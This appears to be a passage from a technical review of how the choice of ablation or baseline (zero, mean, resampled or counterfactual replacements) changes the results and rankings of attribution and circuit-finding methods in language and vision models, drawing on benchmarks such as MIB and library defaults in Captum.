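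The editor test still isn't neutral, even though its text is natural. The editor is meant to change the prediction, and it may do so by editing a position that the model barely used. In Kim and colleagues' sentence, an editor allowed to rewrite only the comma can replace it with "not" and bring the positive score below one half. A method that highlighted the comma would then pass at the first step, just like one that highlighted "great".

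Integrated gradients may also have done badly here because of its own baseline. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero embedding as the baseline and took only five steps along the path. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models with a zero baseline, because the part of the path near zero is out of distribution and has large gradients that dominate the average. In its example, early tokens get most of the credit and the decisive word, "Columbia", gets little.

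Other papers use different baselines for integrated gradients. *AxBench* (2025) uses the embedding of a single space. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers zero, mask, padding and mean embeddings for RoBERTa, and looks for a baseline that gives an output close to zero, so that the scores add up to the model's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has the best-founded choice, a mask token, because its model is trained to fill in masked tokens at every position, so the token represents missing information. Autoregressive models have no equivalent, so a comparison between the two kinds of model can't simply use the same baseline for both.

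No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's comparison on a newer language model. Recent tests typically use one replacement each. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* hides up to 20% of the tokens from attention. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, swaps words in the question for padding tokens. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters and reports that its own method ranks first or second on every model and dataset. None of these results shows whether the methods would rank the same under another paper's replacement.

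*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests attribution methods on six language models and warns that results depend on how the test removes tokens, so comparisons should use identical removals. Its own test substitutes other tokens throughout. The comparison is fair in one respect, since every method is tested the same way, but it doesn't show whether a different substitute would change which method does best.

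Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, keep the replacement and correct the model's output instead. They measure how far the mix of predicted classes shifts when parts of the input are missing, then fit a small linear correction to the class scores so that predictions on these inputs match those on intact ones. They apply this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model, on medical exam questions, replacing each missing word with the string "UNKWORDS". The correction reduces the shift and takes much less computation than the retraining that Hase and colleagues recommend. However, Sridhar and colleagues show its effect on LIME and SHAP explanations only for brain scans, so it is unknown whether it would change how methods rank on text.

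## Does the choice of ablation change which circuit-finding method wins?

Researchers usually compare circuit-finding methods by ablating everything outside the circuit each method finds. If a circuit contains 1% of a model's connections, the other 99% carry replacement values during the test.

### What the empty circuit scores

Papers often report a circuit's faithfulness as a fraction of the intact model's performance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

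$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures performance on the task, usually by the *logit difference*, which is the model's raw score for the correct next token minus its raw score for a wrong one. $m(M)$ is the value for the intact model, $m(C)$ is the value with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with every component ablated (the "empty circuit"). A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the intact model and 0 if it does only as well as the empty circuit.

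The empty circuit's score depends on the ablation. Suppose the intact model scores 4 on the name task and the circuit scores 3. If the replacement activations are averages over many sentences with unrelated names, they don't raise either name above the other, so the empty circuit scores 0 and the faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. If they come from the same sentence with the two names' roles swapped, the empty circuit behaves as the intact model would on the swapped sentence, so it scores −4 and the faithfulness is (3 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.875. In a real experiment the circuit's score of 3 would change too, because the circuit takes some of its inputs from the replaced activations.

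Miller and colleagues found a case of this in the language model Pythia-2.8B, on the task of recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample ablation reduced it to 0%, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and the model named that sport.

This normalisation alone can't reorder methods on a single task. Circuits for one task, tested with one ablation, share the same $m(M)$ and $m(\varnothing)$, so the circuit with the highest $m(C)$ also has the highest $f(C)$. But the normalisation can change the order of averages over several tasks. Suppose method A's circuits score 3 and 2 on two tasks, method B's score 2 and 3, and the intact model scores 4 on both. If the empty circuits score 0 on both tasks, both methods average a faithfulness of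 0.625. If the empty circuit for the first task scored −4 instead, A would average 0.6875 and B would average 0.75, because the larger denominator shrinks A's lead on that task.

For a change of ablation to reorder methods on one task, it has to change the scores of their circuits by different amounts.

### One circuit under several tests

The circuit for the name task in GPT-2 is the most studied circuit in a language model. The researchers who found it reported a faithfulness of 87%, meaning that the circuit's logit difference was 87% of the model's. This is the formula above with $m(\varnothing)$ set to 0. Their test replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its mean over prompts that contain three different names. It did the same to the circuit's own heads, except at the token positions where the circuit is supposed to use them. Miller and colleagues rescored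 the circuit with several variations on this test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only when the test ablates whole heads |
| Ablating connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Ignoring token positions | Lower |
| Taking the mean over more prompts | Higher |
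| Averaging the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one of them receives. The circuit's discoverers described it as a set of connections at particular token positions, so a test of connections at those positions fits their description best. That test gave a median score well above 100%, meaning the ablated model preferred the right name more strongly than the intact model did. The circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour, so this isn't a better result than 87%.

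The lower scores under resample ablation fit Li and Janson's idea of spoofing, since a resampled activation can carry a single wrong name more strongly than an average over many prompts does. This may also be why the score rose with the number of prompts in the mean. The original test used about seven prompts per sentence template, and a mean over so few can still contain traces of their names. The term "mean ablation" therefore doesn't fully specify the replacement value, which also depends on how many prompts are averaged.

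The last row of the table is about how scores are averaged across prompts. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Even without these outliers, the middle half of the prompts' scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

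Ablating connections instead of heads doesn't always raise the score. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that a small four-layer model uses to complete the documentation of Python functions. The researchers who found it had tested it by resampling heads. Resampling connections would have given them significantly less reason to trust it, while replacing connections with their means would have given them more.

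These experiments all vary how a single circuit is tested, so they don't show that the ranking of two methods would change. They imply that a new circuit's score is comparable with the published 87% only if both scores come from the same test. Miller and colleagues surveyed seven circuit studies, and no two used the same protocol.

### Matching the correct answer to the ablation

Miller and colleagues' experiment on compiled models does compare methods. In the Tracr model that reports the proportion of x's in a string, the connection from the input to the attention head belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model, and another that reverses a list, to compare three ways of finding circuits:

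- *ACDC* works backwards from the output and ablates each connection in turn to see whether it matters.
- *Subnetwork probing* trains a mask that ablates as many components as possible while keeping the output close to the original.
- *Head importance scoring* uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each component, as attribution patching does.

Each method produces a series of increasingly large circuits as the threshold for including a connection falls. A method scores higher the more correct connections it adds before incorrect ones. Conmy and colleagues took the zero-ablation circuits as correct, and no method could recover them fully, because all three use or approximate resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues took the resample-ablation circuits as correct, all three methods recovered them perfectly on both models.

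Miller and colleagues also rewrote subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to score connections directly. Both methods originally scored components, and Conmy and colleagues had converted those scores by including every connection between two sufficiently important components. The perfect scores could therefore come from the new correct answer, the rewriting, or both.

The effects of these two changes can be separated. Miller and colleagues tested the rewritten methods against both versions of the correct circuit, so the improvement from one version to the other comes only from the change of correct answer. ACDC scored connections from the start, so rewriting can't explain its improvement either. In an appendix, Miller and colleagues instead kept the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer and ran both a component version and a connection version of each method.

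The rewriting was also necessary for methods that score components, as one can work out from the proportion model. The input and the attention head both belong to the correct circuit under either ablation, so these methods must include both to find all the correct connections. The conversion rule then adds the connection between them, which is wrong under resample ablation, so no threshold can produce exactly the right circuit. Subnetwork probing and head importance scoring needed both the rewriting and the matching answer to recover the circuit perfectly, while ACDC needed only the matching answer.

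With both changes made, the three methods tie on the two compiled models, so these models give no reason to prefer any one method. The mismatched comparison penalised every method for leaving out a connection that has no effect under the ablation used. Any ranking from that comparison would depend partly on where each method happened to place that connection.

### A benchmark with fixed counterfactuals

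Few models come with a known program, so MIB tests methods mainly on trained language models. Mueller and colleagues use GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They don't test every model on every task, which leaves eleven combinations of model and task.

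Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner, because Mueller and colleagues hold that the counterfactual "defines the task to a large extent". In the name task, a sentence in which Nick offers John a nail is paired with one in which Bob makes the offer. An arithmetic problem is paired with one that has different numbers. Because the partners are fixed, differences between two methods can't come from using different replacement prompts.

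A circuit-finding method assigns a score to every connection. Mueller and colleagues use these scores to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate the faithfulness at each size. They then take two areas, where $k$ is the proportion of connections in the circuit:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that behave like the model, and 0 is best. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, its CPR would be 1.5 and its CMD would be 0.5. If their faithfulness were 0.5 at every size, both CPR and CMD would be 0.5.

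Mueller and colleagues ran attribution patching on connections with counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation, and scored every resulting circuit with counterfactual ablation. The table gives the three combinations for which all versions ran. "Names" is the name task and "choice" is the multiple-choice task.

| Ablation used in the search | CMD, GPT-2 names | CMD, Qwen names | CMD, Qwen choice | CPR, GPT-2 names | CPR, Qwen names | CPR, Qwen choice |
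|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| None (random circuits) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Searching with counterfactuals gives a better CMD than searching with means on all eleven combinations of model and task, and a better CPR on nine. Both exceptions are on the name task. On Llama, mean search leads by 0.98 to 0.85. On Qwen, counterfactual search does slightly worse than random circuits. Mean search on Qwen fell from 0.71 to 0.34 on a held-out set of prompts, though, so its lead there may be mostly noise.

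These differences are large enough to change how attribution patching ranks against another method. *Information flow routes* finds circuits without ablating anything, by checking how similar one component's output is to what a later component receives. By CPR, attribution patching beats it on nine of the eleven combinations when attribution patching searches with counterfactuals, but on only four when it searches with means. On the held-back prompts, the counts are eight and three. Some of the margins are small, such as 0.34 against 0.36 on the easy science questions with Llama. The margins are larger on the name task in GPT-2, where information flow routes scores 0.58 and attribution patching scores 1.20 with counterfactuals and 0.29 with means.

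By CMD, however, attribution patching beats information flow routes on all eleven combinations with either ablation. Whether the search ablation changes the winner therefore depends on which area a paper reports.

Mueller and colleagues report that a refinement of attribution patching performs best on average. It averages the gradient over five steps between the counterfactual input and the original, as integrated gradients does. They ran it only with counterfactuals, so they showed its lead for only one search ablation and one test ablation.

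### Does scoring with counterfactuals favour searching with them?

Mueller and colleagues describe the advantage of counterfactual search as expected, because the search resembles the test and because counterfactual pairs more precisely isolate the distinction that defines the task.

If the resemblance explains the advantage, circuits found with mean ablation should do better when tested with mean ablation. If counterfactual search is more precise, its circuits should also win under other tests. MIB's results can't distinguish these explanations because they score faithfulness only with counterfactual ablation. Given how matching affected the attribution methods above, it is reasonable to infer that the benchmark favours methods that search with counterfactuals, but MIB doesn't test this.

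One part of MIB gives some evidence without using an ablation to score the circuits. Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer model to do the name task through a circuit they had specified, then measured how well each method separated that circuit's connections from the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. Attribution patching scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal ablation and 0.73 with counterfactuals, the reverse of the usual order on the faithfulness tests. This result would be expected if counterfactual search did better on those tests partly because it resembles them.

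The evidence is weak, though. The gaps are at most 0.05 and come from one small model on one task. Another method that searches with counterfactuals got the highest score on this model, 0.81. Exact patching with counterfactuals scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because they ran exact patching on fewer examples.

The gradient estimate may also explain part of the advantage. Zhang and Wang found that the error of attribution patching depends on the replacement value. Searching with mean ablation may therefore have done worse because the estimates were worse, even if means would be just as good with exact patching. MIB includes exact patching only with counterfactuals, so its results don't rule this out. For MIB's version of optimal ablation, Mueller and colleagues trained the constants in advance to save computation, whereas Li and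 Janson prefer to train them together with the circuit.

A defender of the benchmark could reply that the resemblance is intended. If the counterfactual defines the task, a search that uses mean ablation targets the circuit for a slightly different task and should score lower. This is like the argument for treating a baseline as part of the question, and it has the same limit. It justifies calling counterfactual search the right tool for this task, but it doesn't show whether attribution patching is a better rule than information flow routes.

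### A comparison scored with several ablations

To separate a method's effect on the score from the ablation's effect, we need to score the same methods with more than one ablation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for integrated gradients and *relevance patching*. Relevance patching replaces a network's nonlinear operations with linear stand-ins when it computes gradients. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in this experiment.

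The task is subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Each method ranks the model's units, such as single neurons, and the highest-ranked ones form the circuit. Arora and colleagues calculate the circuit's faithfulness with the formula above. They also ablate the circuit itself and measure how much performance is left, which should be close to 0. They call this measure completeness, but it is unrelated to the integrated gradients property of the same name.

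| Replacement used by both methods | Ablation used by the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence with the other number ("The parent") | Mean | Relevance patching ahead in almost all settings |
| Zero | Mean | Relevance patching ahead |
| Zero | Zero | Relevance patching ahead |

The last two rows are the most useful here because both methods use the same replacement in both rows, and only the test's ablation changes. Switching the test from mean to zero ablation makes it match the replacement both methods use, so neither gains an unfair advantage. The order of the methods stays the same. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on the paired sentences.

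Arora and colleagues also ran relevance patching on MIB, which adds a test with counterfactual ablation. The table gives the CMD on Llama-3.1 8B for each of the five tasks and their average.

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
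| Integrated gradients on inputs, counterfactual | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients on activations, counterfactual | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The last row shows integrated gradients on activations, the version used in the agreement task. Relevance patching has a better average than this version on MIB too, so it leads under mean, zero and counterfactual tests. However, nearly all of its lead on MIB comes from the science questions.

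Arora and colleagues overstate the result when they call relevance patching the best attribution method on the benchmark. Its average ties with plain attribution patching's, and is slightly behind in the table's rounded figures, at 0.084 to 0.080. They also report only the best of the variants they tried, which gives relevance patching a small advantage over methods with one entry.

The two rows for attribution patching show how much the search ablation matters by comparison. The method ties for first place with counterfactuals, but with means its average almost doubles and it falls behind integrated gradients on inputs. That 0.07 increase is nearly as large as the 0.08 gap between the best and worst methods that use counterfactuals in this table.

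Arora and colleagues also compare different units for building circuits, including neurons and features from *sparse autoencoders*, separately trained networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero on any given input. Zero ablation may disrupt some of these units more than others. Zero is an ordinary value for a feature that is usually off, but the residual stream is never all zeros in normal use. Comparing units only under zero ablation could therefore favour those for which zero is ordinary. Neurons inside the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, gave the smallest good circuits under zero ablation. They also did well under mean ablation, where their smallest good circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from the blocks' outputs, so zero ablation can't fully explain their advantage.

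### Findings rechecked with another ablation

Other studies have rechecked claims about a model's components rather than rankings of methods. They help to explain when a change of ablation matters.

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studies image models that process a picture as a set of tokens. Most tokens represent a patch of the picture, and one summary token represents the whole. Some versions also have four *registers*, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the picture and let the model store global information. Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers after every layer and measured how well simple classifiers could use the model's output. The table gives the results for the small version of DINOv3. In the table, segmentation means labelling the object in each part of a picture.

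| What replaces the registers | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zero | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Mean over 5,000 images | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Registers from other images | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Zeroing the registers makes them look essential, but the other three replacements barely reduce performance. The choice of replacement also changes which tokens seem to matter. Under zero ablation, the registers are far more important for segmentation than the summary token, whose removal doesn't reduce performance. Replacing the registers with a mean doesn't reduce it either, so the difference disappears.

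For classification, however, replacing the summary token with its mean reduces accuracy to 0.1%, exactly as zeroing does. That is chance level for 1,000 classes. Both ablations delete the information the token holds about the particular image. The part of the registers that the model uses is the same for every image, so a mean or another image's registers can supply it, but zeros can't. The input connection in the proportion model is similarly fragile because the positions it carries are the same for every string.

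Parodi and colleagues attribute the damage from zeroing to activations that don't occur in normal use. That is plausible, since zeroing changed the model's attention patterns many times more than mean replacement did. But zeroing also deletes any useful information that all the registers share, and these results can't separate the two causes. They do show that the model doesn't need each image's own register values for these tasks. Zeroing isn't harmful everywhere, since zeroing four random patch tokens lowered the small models' scores by at most one point.

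Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, report a conclusion that held when the ablation changed. They asked whether a task's circuit is consistent (the same parts recur across prompts) and whether it is specific (ablating it reduces performance on its own task more than on other tasks). They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using both integrated gradients and relevance patching.

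| Circuit made of | Method | Reuse (%) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Reuse is the share of one prompt's circuit that also appears in at least half of the other prompts' circuits, and the table gives the median. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits. Circuits of large components have high reuse but a small specificity gap, while circuits of neurons have low reuse and a large gap.

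Li and Subramani used zero ablation for these tests, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. They calculate reuse by comparing lists of components, so the ablation in the later test couldn't have affected it. The specificity gap could have changed, but it subtracts one zero-ablated result from another, so any general damage from zeroing partly cancels. That damage doesn't cancel when an ablated model is compared directly with the intact one, as it was for the registers.

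The size of an effect does not reliably predict whether it will hold under a different ablation. Zeroing DINOv3's registers lowered accuracy by 36.6 points, but the effect vanished under every other replacement. The 29.4-point specificity gap for neurons was smaller, yet the conclusion based on it held.

The conclusion about specificity also held for both circuit-finding methods, even though they found very different circuits. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

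Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, give an example where an experiment without any ablation supports the result. They gave Gemma-2 9B prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the pattern calls for 7. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model followed the pattern 86% of the time. They then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with their values on a matching prompt of ordinary sums, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

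This counterfactual ablation may have deleted an instruction to add one, or it may have inserted evidence for ordinary addition, which would be a form of spoofing. Ye and colleagues' other experiment helps to decide between these possibilities because it removes nothing. They added the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones to the model's activations on prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the natural answer is 3. Together, the added outputs pushed the model towards an answer one higher. The heads therefore carry the instruction to add one, whichever replacement an ablation uses.

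Mean ablation could miss the role of these heads if the mean were taken over off-by-one prompts. Those prompts all require adding one, so their mean might keep that instruction, just as a mean over name-task prompts keeps the information that a name comes next. A mean over ordinary sums would not keep the instruction to add one.

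## Why do comparisons across images, text and components rarely hold the choice fixed?

"Mean ablation" can refer to different replacements even within one language model, and such names are even less precise across pixels, tokens and activations. No replacement value does the same thing to all three. Researchers in each area also have their own conventions, which often become software defaults.

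### One name, different replacements

Any list of numbers can be set to zero, but in an image the colour that zero represents depends on how the pixels were preprocessed. Zero is black on a scale from 0 to 1 and mid-grey on a scale from −1 to 1. Many image models expect pixels with the dataset's mean colour already subtracted, and for those models replacing pixels with zero is the same as replacing them with the mean. The "zero" baselines in two papers may therefore be different colours, and one paper's "zero" baseline may be the same colour as another's "mean" baseline.

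Miller and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that the zero point of an attention head's output is arbitrary. Suppose a head outputs $h(x)$ and its layer adds a constant $b$, so later layers receive $h(x) + b$. We can rewrite the model by adding a constant $c$ to the head's output and subtracting $c$ from $b$. Later layers still receive the same sum, so the model gives the same output for every input. But zero ablation leaves $b$ in the first version and $b - c$ in the second, so it can make the head look important in one version and unimportant in the other. Mean ablation leaves the head's average output plus $b$ in both. GPT-2 has constants in both the head and the layer, so one could rewrite it this way.

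Means and resampled values avoid this problem, but what they remove depends on the dataset. The name task uses 15 sentence templates, so two prompts from the same template differ mainly in their names, and resampling between them removes little else. Two ImageNet photographs may share only a rough range of colours, so resampling between them replaces nearly everything.

Blurring works on photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but neighbouring words tend not to be. The average of the embeddings for "not" and "great", for example, corresponds to neither word. The attention heads in a layer have no meaningful order, so they have no neighbours to average.

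Counterfactual pairs are easy to make for templated text. Given a template and a list of names, a program can produce thousands of pairs that differ only in the names. Pairs are harder to make for photographs. To remove a bird, a researcher has to fill in whatever was behind it and perhaps remove a shadow too. Shih and colleagues had to train an image generator to produce their counterfactual baselines. MIB has a fixed counterfactual for every prompt, but all its tasks are text.

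Some datasets come with pairs, though these may not isolate a single detail. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. Reward models are trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and Nadaf uses these pairs for activation patching. But the two answers can differ in length, tone and factual content at once, so patching between them doesn't show which difference mattered.

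Ancona and colleagues did use the same replacement, zero, for both images and text. They compared four gradient-based attribution methods and occlusion on image classifiers and on two models that classify film reviews. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and set the features in each set to zero. They then correlated the drop in output with the sum of those features' attribution scores, and repeated this for different values of $n$.

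They used zero to be consistent with the related literature. The number was the same throughout, but it meant mid-grey in a photograph and has no such meaning in a review. Zero also favored occlusion when $n = 1$, because occlusion with a zero baseline is defined as the drop that the test measures. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline is likewise guaranteed to match that drop when $n$ covers every feature. The study included no methods for scoring internal components, where zero would have had a different meaning again.

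### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

Researchers can patch when they have counterfactual pairs, and often ablate with zeros when they don't. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that these two operations measure different things in a simplified model.

In this model, each component adds a fixed direction to a running total, multiplied by a number $\alpha(x)$ that depends on the input. The output is a weighted sum of the result, and its sign determines the model's decision. Let $\beta$ be the effect of one unit of $\alpha$ on the output. Patching takes the component's value from a donor input $x_A$ and inserts it into a run on a receiver input $x_B$. "Ablation" in this theorem means editing the weights so that the component's term disappears, which here has the same effect as replacing $\alpha(x_B)$ with zero.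 The changes in output are

$$\text{patching: } \beta\big(\alpha(x_A) - \alpha(x_B)\big), \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta\,\alpha(x_B)$$

Patching and ablation are both cases of the formula for a linear model, with the replacement set to $\alpha(x_A)$ for patching and 0 for ablation. The patching effect therefore depends on how much the component's level differs between the two inputs, while the ablation effect depends only on its level on the receiver. Neither effect limits the size of the other.

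In a numerical example from Khemais, two components with $\beta = 1$ each have the value 1 on $x_A$ and −½ on $x_B$, and the output is their sum. The output is 2 on $x_A$ and −1 on $x_B$, so the model makes opposite decisions on the two inputs. Patching either component's value from $x_A$ into the run on $x_B$ raises the output by 1.5, to ½, and reverses the decision. Ablating either one raises the output by only ½, to −½, and the decision stands. An experimenter would therefore call each component sufficient to change the decision if they only patched, but dispensable if they only ablated.

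Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy between components, but it can occur with only one. If we keep a single component with the same two values and subtract a constant ½ from the output, the output is ½ on $x_A$ and −1 on $x_B$, and again patching reverses the decision while ablation doesn't. The more basic reason is that patching removes one value and inserts another. In this example, removing the old value lowers the output by ½, and inserting the new one lowers it by a further 1. Li and Janson call the second effect spoofing.

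The same formulas can reverse a ranking. The table shows two components with $\beta = 1$.

| Component | Value on $x_A$ | Value on $x_B$ | Change from patching | Change from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 | +1 | −4 |
| Q | 1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Q produces the largest change under patching, while P produces the largest change under ablation. P is like the registers in DINOv3, which look essential under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

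The theorem assumes that removing one component doesn't alter the others, which is false in a real transformer. Khemais trained small transformers on an artificial task and tested 39 ablations. The larger the measured interaction between components, the worse the simplified model predicted the result, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 ablations, the interaction seemed to separate good predictions cleanly from bad ones, but this separation disappeared in the other 25. The formulas are therefore more reliable as a guide to what each operation measures than as predictions for a given network.

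A deletion test on images usually replaces pixels with a fixed colour, so it measures the pixels' effect relative to that colour. A circuit test with paired prompts instead measures the effect of the difference between the two prompts. Putting both results in one table would mix these two quantities, even if every column were labelled "faithfulness".

### Methods that have no baseline

Some methods don't need a baseline to produce their scores because they don't replace anything. A researcher can work out what a component does from its weights, or train a small classifier on a model's activations to find the tokens at which the model represents a concept. But testing those scores by removing what the method found requires choosing how to remove it. If the classifier identifies three tokens, the researcher can delete them, mask them or substitute other words. If it finds a direction in the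 activations, the researcher can set the activation along that direction to zero or to its mean, and the results may differ.

Nadaf's library includes a method of this type. A reward model computes its score by multiplying its final internal vector by a fixed list of weights $w$. That vector is approximately a sum of contributions $a_i$ from the layers, so the score can be split into one part, $w \cdot a_i$, for each component without replacing anything or running the model again.

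Nadaf compared these direct contributions with the effects of activation patching on two reward models. The mean rank correlation was −0.256 for one and −0.027 for the other, so components with large direct contributions did not tend to have large patching effects. Nadaf suggests that other pathways compensate when a component changes. The split also counts only what a component adds directly to the final vector, whereas patching includes the responses of later layers.

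The choice of replacement may matter here too. The library can insert activations from the rejected answer into a run on the preferred one, do the reverse, or use zeros. By Khemais's formulas, the first two measure contrasts and the third measures levels, so a correlation found with one may not hold for another. The low correlations are good evidence that direct contributions predict patching effects poorly on these models, but weaker evidence against the method in general, because the correlations partly depend on the kind of replacement used.

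A method with no baseline, such as MambaLRP, also can't gain from sharing the test's baseline or from a search for the best one.

### Seven circuit studies, seven protocols

Even researchers who study circuits in language models have not settled on one test. The table below shows most of the choices that Miller and colleagues listed for the seven protocols they surveyed. "Original" means the study restored activations from the original prompt while running the model on an altered one. "Altered" means it inserted activations from an altered prompt while running the model on the original. A path is a chain of connections through several components.

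| Subject | What the study replaced | Replacement | Token positions | Where it replaced activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads and neurons | Original | All | In the circuit |
| Recall of facts | Layers | Original | Specific | In the circuit |
| Name task | Heads (paths in the search) | Mean | Specific | Outside the circuit |
| Automatic circuit search (ACDC) | Connections | Altered | All | Outside the circuit |
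| Python documentation | Heads | Original | All (specific in the search) | In the circuit |
| Comparing numbers | Paths | Altered | All | Outside the circuit |
| Athletes' sports | Paths | Altered | Specific | Outside the circuit |

Three studies used original activations, three used altered ones and one used means. None used zeros, which are common in tests on images. Some of the differences are small. The number-comparison study differs from the ACDC study only in replacing whole paths instead of single connections, and from the study of athletes' sports only in the token positions. The studies on the name task and Python documentation used different protocols to find a circuit and to test it.

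Replacements are also hard to compare across studies because they were used in different places. Every study that restored original activations did so inside the circuit, and every study that used altered activations or means put them outside it. These two designs test different things. Restoring a circuit's activations in a run on an altered prompt lets the restored information reach components outside the circuit, and those components may help produce the right answer. Replacing every connection outside the circuit blocks that route. A circuit could therefore pass the first test and fail the second, even if both used the same pair of prompts.

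The seven studies date from 2020 to 2023. Each used a protocol suited to its own question, and the protocols did not need to match until someone wanted to compare the resulting circuits or the methods that found them.

### What software does when nobody chooses

Many researchers compute attributions with existing software, which uses a default replacement value if the user doesn't supply one. Captum, a widely used library for PyTorch models, has several defaults. Its *Feature Ablation* page lists zero as the default for inputs, and its *Utilities* page lists the defaults for text. Its code for ablating a layer sets each neuron to zero by default.

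| Part to be explained | Default replacement | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 0 | Black, mid-grey or the mean colour, depending on scaling |
| Token | Entry 0 in the vocabulary | An unknown token in some models, padding in BERT, an exclamation mark in GPT-2 |
| Phrase in a template | Empty text | The phrase disappears and the text becomes shorter |
| Neuron | 0 | An ordinary value for some neurons and an unusual one for others |

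Three of the four defaults involve the number zero but otherwise have little in common. The token default is the strangest, because its zero is a position in a list, not a quantity. According to the documentation, entry 0 is commonly the unknown token, but in GPT-2 it is "!", so a user who keeps the default measures the effect of replacing each word with an exclamation mark.

The sources openly leave the choice of baseline or replacement to the user. In an example in *Utilities*, the user chooses replacements that turn "He feels depressed right now" into "It feels neutral right now". *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* tells users to choose the baseline carefully and mentions black, white and the average of the two as common choices for images.

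Software for scoring explanations also has default baselines. The Quantus toolkit replaces pixels with black by default in its pixel-flipping test. The PnPXAI toolkit uses a default baseline of 0.0 for MuFidelity, a test that masks groups of pixels and compares the change in output with those pixels' attribution scores.

When two tools run with their defaults, the method's baseline can match the test's by accident. Captum's occlusion replaces pixels with zero by default. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, zero is black, so occlusion uses the same replacement as a test that blackens pixels. If the mean colour was subtracted first, zero is the mean colour, and the two replacements differ. Image preprocessing can therefore give occlusion the advantage of a matched baseline, regardless of how good the method is.

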